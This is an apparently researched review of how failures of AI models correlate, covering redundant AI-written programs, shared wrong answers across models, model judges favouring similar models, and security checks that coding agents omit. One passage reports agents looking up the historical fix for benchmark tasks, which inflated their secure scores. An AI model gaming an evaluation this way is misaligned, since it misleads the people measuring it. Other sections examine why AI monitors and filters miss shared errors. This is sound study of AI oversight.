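Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among three and five programs to measure the effect of overlapping failures. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if it got every test right. On average, a single program was reliable in 88% of cases, a vote among three in 90%, and a vote among five in 91%. About 68% of the admitted programs passed every test including the edge cases, so these figures probably cover only the ordinary tests.

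Whether a gain of three percentage points is good depends on how much was possible. The researchers therefore define redundancy effectiveness as

(R_vote − R_single) / (R_indep − R_single),

where R_vote is the reliability of the vote, R_single is the average reliability of its members, and R_indep is what the vote would achieve if their failures were independent. A value of 1 means that voting delivers everything independence promises, and 0 means that it adds nothing. For five programs the value was 0.44. Independence would have raised reliability to about 95%, and the actual vote covered less than half the distance.

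The next table gives the same measure for groups that share a model, a language or a prompt, and for groups that mix them.

| What the group shares or mixes | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model makes by far the biggest difference. With three programs, all twelve models gained more when the other two programs came from other models than when all three were their own. Changing the prompt hardly matters, even when it asks for an unconventional solution.

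The results also depend on which models write the programs. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score of any two models, 0.80, and groups of five programs from these two reached an effectiveness of 0.69. For two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen coding model, groups of five programs did worse than single programs.

A mixed group is not always the better choice. Groups of five programs from a single model were reliable in 94% of cases, compared with 91% for mixed groups, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so more of the single-model groups came from them. GPT-OSS alone was reliable in 98% of cases, and its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, was reliable in 97%. A developer who replaces some of the strongest model's programs with weaker ones for variety may end up with a worse system.

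Code that looks different can still fail in the same way. In the study, pairs of C++ programs by different models averaged 0.55 on CodeBLEU, a measure of how similar two programs are in wording and structure, while pairs by the same model averaged 0.76. The differences were mostly on the surface, and the programs' data flow was more alike.

Similarity of this kind can also make agreement a misleading guide to the right answer. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, had ten small open models propose ten fixes each for 525 real Java bugs. Together the models could fix 205 bugs, while the best one alone could fix 112. The researchers then chose ten candidates per bug and counted a success if any of the ten passed the tests. Taking one candidate from each model fixed 97 bugs. Taking the ten that most resembled the rest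 by CodeBLEU fixed only 25, and taking ten that differed from each other fixed 164. The researchers call the failure of consensus a "popularity trap", but it is partly explained by the fact that ten near-copies of one fix amount to a single attempt.

### Languages and harnesses

The evidence is mixed on whether programs written in different languages fail more independently. In the anti-missile experiment, 55% of pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of pairs in the same language, counting only pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reanalysed the data, with slightly different counts, and also found no clear difference between the three languages.

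A third experiment found a larger effect. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write programs for three contest problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal. On one problem, they compared pairs whose members each failed on 1 in 20,000 tests on average. Two AI-written programs drawn at random failed together about four times as often as independence predicts, while a C++ program paired with a Java program failed together less than half as often as predicted. The second result would be a negative correlation, which Littlewood and Miller's theory allows.

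However, this result rests on very few faulty programs. The researchers reached such low failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs until nearly all the rest were perfect, and they warn that a single remaining type of fault can then inflate the result. Only five of the 1,698 C++ programs that commercial models contributed on this problem had any fault.

Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. On two of the three problems, higher temperatures made pairs of AI-written programs overlap less, but many more programs were unusable.

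The effect of the harness is harder to isolate. In the anti-missile experiment, 65% of failing pairs from the same harness failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of failing pairs from different harnesses. But each harness ran its own set of models, so the small difference could come from the harnesses or the models.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) separates the effect of the model from that of the harness by running four models in each of four harnesses on 45 software tasks. No harness was best for every model. Codex was best for a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and OpenCode was best for MiniMax and Kimi. The harness can also change where a run goes wrong. According to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), restricting a Mistral model to the command line lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points. The share of its failed runs that went wrong at the step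 of finding the right file rose from 16% to 41%. Neither paper measures whether agents in different harnesses fail on the same inputs.

### One program by a person, one by a model

Almeida and colleagues had a second reason for choosing old contest problems: people had submitted thousands of solutions to them before language models became common. The researchers could therefore pair AI-written programs with programs certainly written by humans. They looked at how often both programs in a pair failed the same test.

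The published ratios can be converted into multiples of the rate that independence predicts. On the first problem, with programs that fail 1 time in 10,000, two human-written programs failed together about 60 times as often as independence predicts, two AI-written programs about 3 times as often, and one of each about 1.6 times as often. On another problem, with programs that fail 1 time in 100,000, the multiples were about 470 for two human-written programs, 840 for two AI-written programs and 250 for one of each. Mixed pairs came closest to independence on both problems, but were still far from it on the second.

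The first problem explains some of the difference. It gives two numbers and asks for the longest sequence that any starting number between them produces. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, and those by commercial models only about 2.5%. Exactly 3,725 tests put the larger number first, so many people had apparently assumed ascending order. The models mostly avoided this mistake, but they may have seen the problem before. It has been online for years, along with discussions of it, and the researchers acknowledge that such exposure could affect their results. Models would not have this advantage when working from a newly written specification for a safeguard.

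The third problem, by contrast, was harder for the models than for people. People found most of the 99 tests moderately difficult, but more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed on 98 of them. The researchers suspect that the models got details such as the exact output format wrong, even if their mathematics was sound.

### Newer models and larger tasks

None of these three experiments tested security code. A filter or permission check has to handle hostile inputs, and its specification may be much vaguer than a contest problem's. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are self-contained and have one correct behaviour. That is reasonable, but larger tasks also leave more room for different designs, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

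The age of the models is another limit. Most of those in the 224-problem experiment, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini, were small or old even when the experiment appeared. The anti-missile experiment used stronger models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but each combination of model, harness and language wrote only one program, so a second run might give different counts. No one appears to have repeated either experiment with the strongest models of late 2026.

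Newer agents can write more reliable programs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), AI-written versions of ten standard Linux utilities failed less often under random testing than the existing human-written ones. But lower failure rates don't show whether programs written by different agents still fail on the same inputs.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined how seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did on more realistic work, a set of 500 real software issues. The models failed 28% of the time on average. If their failures were independent, all seven would fail on fewer than one issue in 6,000, but all seven failed on 64 of the 500. Ranking the issues only by how many of 16 other models had failed on them placed a failed attempt above a successful one 92% of the time.

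The best of the seven models solved 77% of the issues, and 87% were solved by at least one model. Shi and Assunção found a gap about as large when they simulated models that differed only in overall ability and luck, where the same issues were hard for every model. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that different models are good at different things. They also analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models. The difficulty of the issue explained 53% of the variation in results, luck from run to run explained 42%, and one model's particular strengths on particular issues explained under 5%. In that case, much of the benefit of asking a second model may come simply from making a second attempt.

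This result doesn't contradict the larger effect of model choice on contest problems. Those experiments compare which tests a faulty program fails, whereas this one compares only whether an agent solves the whole issue. It therefore can't distinguish between two agents that fail the same issue for different reasons. Shi and Assunção also say they have not yet measured how much specialization their simulation could detect.

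In all these experiments, each agent worked without seeing another agent's code. But a developer who wants a second check on an existing safeguard may well show the model the first one. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, tested this case. A program had compared two public satellite catalogues and reported that they disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit. The correct number was about 220. The program had misread status codes and, for example, treated a landed spacecraft as still in orbit if it had earlier docked with another.

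Rovai showed the faulty code to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for a second way of computing the number. Of 75 new programs, 72 returned 932. Forbidding the models to reuse the existing code made little difference, and neither did giving them the catalogue's definitions of the status codes. Of the 30 programs written with those definitions, 29 repeated the error, some with comments that cited the documentation. Only one program, written by Opus, would have exposed the mistake. It checked whether every status code had a known meaning, found some that didn't, and stopped and listed them instead of giving a number. The experiment covers one task and one model family, and no model could look anything up.

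## How alike are the errors of models from different companies?

Rovai's three models all came from one company, and a competitor's model might catch more. The experiments on generated programs offer some support for this, since mixing models helped more than mixing languages or prompts, but they involved a couple of dozen models at most. Researchers have compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models made the same mistake.

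### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%. Most questions there have nine wrong options, and random picks would agree 12.7% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picks would.

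Random picking is a low baseline, however, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Suppose that when models answer a question incorrectly, they choose one of the three wrong options 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Two unrelated models would then choose the same wrong option in 53.5% of the cases where both are wrong.

Sharing a company raised the expected agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 points on HELM. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points, and models of similar size also agreed more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM. These estimates hold the other factors fixed, so accurate models tended to share more errors even if different companies had built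 them on different architectures.

Company names can also be a poor guide to whether two models make similar errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

### CAPA, a measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which compares two models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

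CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 80% × 80% = 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 20% × 20% = 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 1.33% of all questions. They would therefore be expected to agree on 64% + 1.33% = 65.33% of questions.

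Now suppose both models are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 12. They agree on 80 questions, so CAPA is (0.80 − 0.6533) / (1 − 0.6533) = 0.42. It would be 0.54 if all 12 wrong answers matched and 0.19 if none did. An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong, so it is 0.50 in all three cases.

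The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If one model favours the first of two options by 51% to 49% and another favours the second by the same margin, their final choices differ even though both models are almost evenly split. CAPA counts this as about 50% agreement, whereas comparing only their final choices would give 0%.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On both sets of questions, models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. This matches the result of Kim and colleagues, but the two findings are only partly independent because both teams used the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued among models of late 2026.

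### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, a Llama model scored 51% and a small Qwen model scored 41%. But one judge, the largest Qwen model in the test, marked 71% of the small Qwen model's free-text answers as correct and only 67% of the Llama model's.

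Across the nine judges, the correlation between CAPA and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Some of this arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for the judged model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The effect was generally stronger for smaller judges. Judges also favored similar models from outside their own family, so excluding a model from judging itself or others in its family doesn't fully remove the bias.

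Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This marked a wrong answer as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that the grading model had got wrong. A model that reviews code for a safeguard could likewise accept an oversight that it shares with the code's author.

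### Shared flaws or hard questions?

CAPA's expected agreement assumes that all questions are equally hard, so it doesn't account for Eckhardt and Lee's point that uneven difficulty alone can cause joint failures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much this assumption matters. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

A reanalysis of answers from both leaderboards used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

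The models may still share flaws that this method misses, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation between them emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, a detailed enough description of the questions will make the models look independent.

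Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain much of why more capable models make more similar errors. Shared bias and difficulty would still call for different remedies, because a model with different training might avoid a bias that the others share but fail on a question that is hard for any model.

### Two verdicts, allow or block

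A filter usually has only two possible verdicts, so two filters that both miss a dangerous command always give the same wrong answer. The 60% figure from HELM is therefore little direct evidence about filters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is from the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. For filters with two verdicts, the second chance is always 100%, so only the first can vary.

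True-or-false claims are a closer comparison. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families and measured how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

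The first term is the value if the errors were independent, and the second is the effect of their correlation. For most of their analysis, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

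The formula shows how this can happen. If both models accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 gives a joint error rate of 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2%. But if the model from the other family accepts 26% of false claims, the joint error rate is again 9.8%, even at the lower correlation. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

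This is consistent with the larger benefit that Nogueira and colleagues found from mixing models. They compared mixed groups with groups of programs written by a single model, whereas two models from one family already differ in size or version.

### Why pairs cannot reveal what defeats everyone

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen asked how often every model in a large pool fails on the same question. If this rate is β, a system that returns one of its models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − β, because it is wrong whenever all the models are. This holds whether the system takes a vote or picks a model for each question.

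β cannot be estimated from the correlation between pairs of models. A small example, adapted from Chen's proof, shows why. Each of the two pools below has three models, A, B and C, and four questions.

| Question | Models that fail in the first pool | Models that fail in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, every model fails on two of the four questions and every pair fails together on one, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But the models in the first pool never all fail on the same question, while those in the second all fail on one of the four. Pairwise figures don't show whether C also makes the errors that A and B share, so finding out how often the whole pool fails requires counting the questions that every model misses.

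Chen did so with 67 models from 21 providers. In the June 2026 results, all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, so β was 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Chen concluded that the models shared a blind spot that the pairwise correlations understated.

### Seventeen failures that were not failures

That conclusion was wrong about the models. In September 2026, Chen published an audit of the 17 questions in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). Sixteen had grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. The other involved a truncated answer. The corrected count was 0 of 330, and the best model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 98.8%.

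Other results changed too. In June, all 18 models tested on 63 competitive programming problems had appeared to fail the same five. Once the grading allowed for problems with several correct outputs, at least one model solved each problem. Every model had also appeared to fail ten of 79 science questions when Chen removed the multiple-choice options, but most of those ten made no sense without the options. Among 54 questions that did make sense without them, at least one model answered each correctly under the main grading rule, though every model failed four under the strictest rule. The only remaining question that every model failed was one of 124 from a general knowledge test, and independent raters considered it ambiguous.

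Faulty reference answers can therefore look exactly like a shared blind spot. Suppose models err independently on 5% of questions, and another 5% have reference answers that nothing can match. Every model is marked wrong on the second group, and Chen's formula gives an apparent correlation of 0.49 between any two models.

Wrong answer keys could produce some of the apparent trend with accuracy. Suppose 2% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong and two models err independently. If each model really gets half the questions wrong, the two will seem to choose the same wrong option on about 34% of their shared errors. If each gets only 10% wrong, the figure rises to about 68%, because most of their apparent shared errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. How much this affected the leaderboard studies depends on how many of their keys were wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated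 Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which presents the HELM data, includes a legal question for which the key gives D but no model chose it. Five of the six answers shown are B. A reader can't tell from the answers alone whether the models or the key is wrong.

The remedy is to read the questions that every model misses. OpenAI did something similar with SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, when it looked for likely flaws in the tests by reviewing models' failed attempts. An oracle can also hide a failure by making the same mistake as the programs, as the thirty deletion tests did in the first example.

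### When the right answer is in the minority

Chen's corrected result is compatible with high pairwise correlation. Suppose a tenth of questions are hard, each model independently fails on a hard question with probability 0.8, and no model fails on the others. The correlation between two models' errors is then 0.78. But the chance that 67 such models all fail on a question is 0.1 × 0.8⁶⁷, or about 1 in 30 million.

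On an average hard question, about 13 of the 67 models are right. If the other 54 all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote picks it. The vote would therefore fail on nearly all the hard questions, or 10% of the total, compared with 8% for a single model. The 13 correct answers help only if something identifies them. Chen also concludes from the audited data that the difficulty of knowing which model to trust limits the benefit of combining them.

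When only a minority of models answer a question correctly, they may also have done so by luck. In the June results, each of 130 multiple-choice science questions got a correct answer from at least one of 52 models, while the best single model scored 84.6%. But if 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is only about three in ten million.

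Layered safeguards avoid part of this problem because nobody has to decide which layer is right, but their false alarms add up. If 67 filters each independently blocked 1% of harmless actions, together they would block 49% of them. Three layers would be more realistic, but the three models in the example would still all fail on 5% of inputs. Finding no joint failures among 67 models is therefore little reassurance that three won't fail together. Even for all 67, zero joint failures in 330 questions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

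Smaller panels seem to fail together more often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.391 between the errors of a panel of nine model judges.

By a standard formula, such a panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. This 2026 paper also reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. This could be a habit the judges share or a difference between them and the people who set the labels. As with Chen's 17 questions, the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

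Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But the check misses shared errors when both models accept only the false claim. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the check could prove only that at least 11% were.

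### Where the similarity comes from

The evidence that models resemble each other is stronger than the evidence about why they do. Commonly suspected causes are shared training data, similar training methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Its suggested explanations are overlapping web data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture. But even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four model families made similar mistakes about the features of writing systems, and attributes this to their shared web text. That is plausible,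 but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that text from the effects of other things the families share.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) give more direct evidence about when similarity arises. They took a model that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a vast body of text, and trained it on about a thousand examples of instructions and answers. The examples included some metaphors, but none on the five topics they tested. For most of these topics, the model still used one image more than others, such as time as a river. Adding one training example with the most common image raised its share to between 48% and 92% of answers. Adding one with an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, and for time it took five to seven copies before the model adopted the image.

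Fortier and colleagues conclude that pretraining probably creates the sameness and that later training reveals and amplifies it. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that the trend towards shared mistakes is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues also found that a different architecture may not be enough to make models less alike. Fortier and colleagues' experiment used metaphors, which have no correct answer, so it doesn't show that errors in code arise in the same way.

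The evidence on distillation is mostly indirect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different companies' models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and warns that training a new model on several of them may add less variety than developers expect. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude the effects of distillation, but this wouldn't exclude those effects where a developer had trained on a competitor's outputs.

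Some similarity comes from the test format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small Llama model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. A preference for answer letters would have no obvious counterpart in writing code.

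In theory, models trained on the same data need not make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies replicable learning methods, which usually produce the same result from two different samples of data if their internal random choices are the same. It proves that if such a method runs several times on one sample with fresh random choices, the chance that every run fails on a given input shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. This guarantee can require more data, by a factor that in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the target rate of joint failure. Lowering the target from one in a hundred to one in a million about triples that factor. The proof doesn't show that today's language models learn in this way.

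A developer who can't change how models learn can still choose which models to use. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much structure each pair of models shared by how well their responses compressed together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs that shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, though the average correlation between structural difference and shared errors was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structure was held constant. Groups of five models chosen for structural difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested the method on agents that use tools.

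## Which security checks does AI-written code leave out?

Multiple-choice questions can show that two models share an error, but a permission check can fail because of a missing line even if every line in it is correct. Researchers and security companies have tested AI-written code for such flaws. Their headline figures mostly measure how often models err, but the detailed results also show which checks several models leave out.

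### A login check without an ownership check

Suppose a library's website lets members save private reading lists, and a coding agent writes the function that displays one. The function refuses anyone who hasn't logged in, finds the list with the requested number and shows it. It never checks that the list belongs to the person asking, so any member can read any other member's list.

| Request | Correct result | Actual result |
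|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in and asks for her own list | Show it | Shows it |
| A visitor who hasn't logged in asks for Ana's list | Refuse | Refuses |
| Ana asks for a list that doesn't exist | Report an error | Reports an error |
| Ben logs in and asks for Ana's list | Refuse | Shows it |

A developer who tries out the feature will probably cover the first three rows, and all three tests pass. The fourth test needs a second member, and the request "let members view their saved lists" doesn't mention one. A model that overlooked Ben when writing the function may overlook him again when writing the tests. The security organization OWASP warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that tests by the agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance. It recommends writing the tests for authorization (the rules on who may do what) by hand.

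No general rule determines what the missing check should be. Only the owner should see a reading list, but a librarian may need to see everyone's overdue loans. Database injection, by contrast, has the same fix in library software as in banking software. The flaw occurs when a program mixes a user's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as an instruction. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the text separately from the command.

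A permission check for an AI agent resembles the reading list. An agent may have permission to delete files in general but not a particular file. If models handle flaws well when a general remedy exists but neglect flaws that depend on the application, AI-written safeguards would be weakest in their permission checks.

### Fifteen applications by five agents

The best support for that claim comes from Tenzai, a security startup. It had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three web applications from identical prompts. The prompts described the features and the technology to use but included no security advice. Tenzai searched the 15 applications for vulnerabilities with code scanners and AI hacking agents, and people verified every finding.

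The programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026), where Tenzai presented the work, gives a total of 70 flaws, while SecurityWeek gives 69. Tenzai had hoped to find the safest tool, but its researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin there was no real winner (*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

None of the applications had an exploitable database injection flaw, because the agents consistently used parameterized queries. The agents did much worse on authorization. They managed simple rules reasonably well but made more mistakes as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts explained them in detail.

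This fits the claim, but Tenzai also found that several standard protections were missing almost everywhere, including limits on login attempts and checks that stop other websites from sending requests in a logged-in user's name. There are well-known, general ways to implement both, but the agents hardly ever tried.

Whether AI-written code includes a protection may depend on whether the usual way of writing the feature includes it. Parameterized queries are a common way to write database code, so a model that follows common practice also protects against SQL injection. But a login page works without a limit on attempts, and the reading list works without an ownership check, so someone has to add each of these separately.

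Tenzai's results for cross-site scripting support the same conclusion. This flaw lets one user's text run as code in another user's browser. None of the 15 applications had an exploitable flaw of this kind. The agents' code often failed to clean up users' text, but they built the pages with frameworks, ready-made components that made the text harmless.

Tenzai tested only three designs, and its five agents may not have used five different models, since a harness such as Cursor can run models from several companies. Another security vendor, DryRun Security, found similar gaps when it had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini build two applications. DryRun's chief executive said agents often left out security components or made errors in login logic, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*.

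### When no framework does the work

The security vendor Veracode has tested generated code from more than 100 models, in four programming languages and for four kinds of flaw. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* adds 11 models, each tested on 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, produced secure code on 68% of tasks, while six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. The average for all models Veracode has tested is 56%.

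That average combines very different rates for different kinds of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that only 15% of attempts were secure against cross-site scripting. If the four kinds are weighted equally, the other three must average about 70%.

Cross-site scripting has a general remedy, so a simple version of the claim would lead us to expect a high score. Veracode's result may differ from Tenzai's because Tenzai's agents built whole applications with frameworks that cleaned up text for them. If Veracode's tasks more often left that job to the generated code, the same failure to do it would leave a real flaw.

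With failure rates this high, it hardly matters whether models fail independently, because a second model can't compensate for a check that nearly every model omits. Suppose two models each leave out a protection in 85% of tasks. Even if their successes never coincided, at least one would succeed on only 15% + 15% = 30% of tasks, and both would fail on the other 70%. If they failed independently, both would fail on 85% × 85% ≈ 72%.

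### Tasks that people got wrong first

Agents usually work on existing software, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from the history of open-source Python projects. They collected 186 features in which a programmer had introduced a security flaw that someone later fixed. They removed each feature and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description that explained what it should do but didn't mention the flaw.

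The researchers then ran the project's functional tests and security tests based on those that came with the original fix. The tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness, compared with 13 in *BAXBENCH* (2025), which has models write the server side of 28 web applications across 392 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-Agent harness produced the most working code. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about four-fifths of its working solutions failed the security tests.

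Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has since run newer agents on an earlier, 200-task version of the benchmark. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes two problems the company had to correct first.

Many agents had looked up the historical fix in the project's records or on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-Agent did this in 163 of 200 results, and removing those results lowered its secure score from 64% to 1.5%. The other problem, similar to Chen's faulty answer keys, was that the security tests for 21 tasks required details such as the exact wording of an error message, so a secure solution could fail. Endor Labs dropped these tasks from the scores, which left 179.

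The first three rows of the table come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The rest are September results from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
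| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

SusVibes also gives a harder test of the claim about general rules. Injection, which in this classification includes cross-site scripting, was the largest category in Compagna's analysis, with 70 tasks. The 13 pairs of harness and model he compared securely solved an average of only 5.9% of these tasks, against 15.9% for login and password flaws. The individual weakness they handled best was a text-matching rule that takes extremely long on certain inputs. Its fix is mechanical, and some pairs reached 50%.

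Agents that avoided injection in Tenzai's applications did badly on injection tasks in SusVibes. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. If a programmer used a parameterized query from the start, there was no flaw to fix, so the feature never entered the benchmark. The remaining injection tasks are those where the standard remedy was missing or the project itself was supposed to provide the protection.

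One task, for example, is to write the main function of a library that removes dangerous content from web pages. The original function checked the text before converting unusual characters to ordinary ones, so the conversion could make harmless text dangerous after the check. The function needed to convert the characters first and then check the result.

A filter for an AI agent is more like this library than like one of Tenzai's web applications, because its author is writing the protection that other software will rely on. Models' good record with ready-made protections is therefore little reason to trust the safeguards they write themselves.

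### Why the functional tests still pass

The SusVibes task that most resembles the reading list comes from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The feature displays an error log, which may contain private information. The original programmer published the log as an ordinary static file, and the program serves such files without requiring a login, so anyone on the network could read it.

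A test that requests the log while logged in and compares its text with the expected text would pass with or without the login check. Endor Labs reports that Fable 5.1 was the only model on its leaderboard to solve this task securely (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). The agent first read the code that serves static files and found that it bypassed the login check. That code was in a different file from the one the agent had to change.

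Other omissions don't change what the program displays. Zhao and colleagues describe a password check in Django, a widely used web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version does extra work so that its answer takes about as long as any other. Claude Sonnet 4's version gave the correct answer immediately, so an outsider could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

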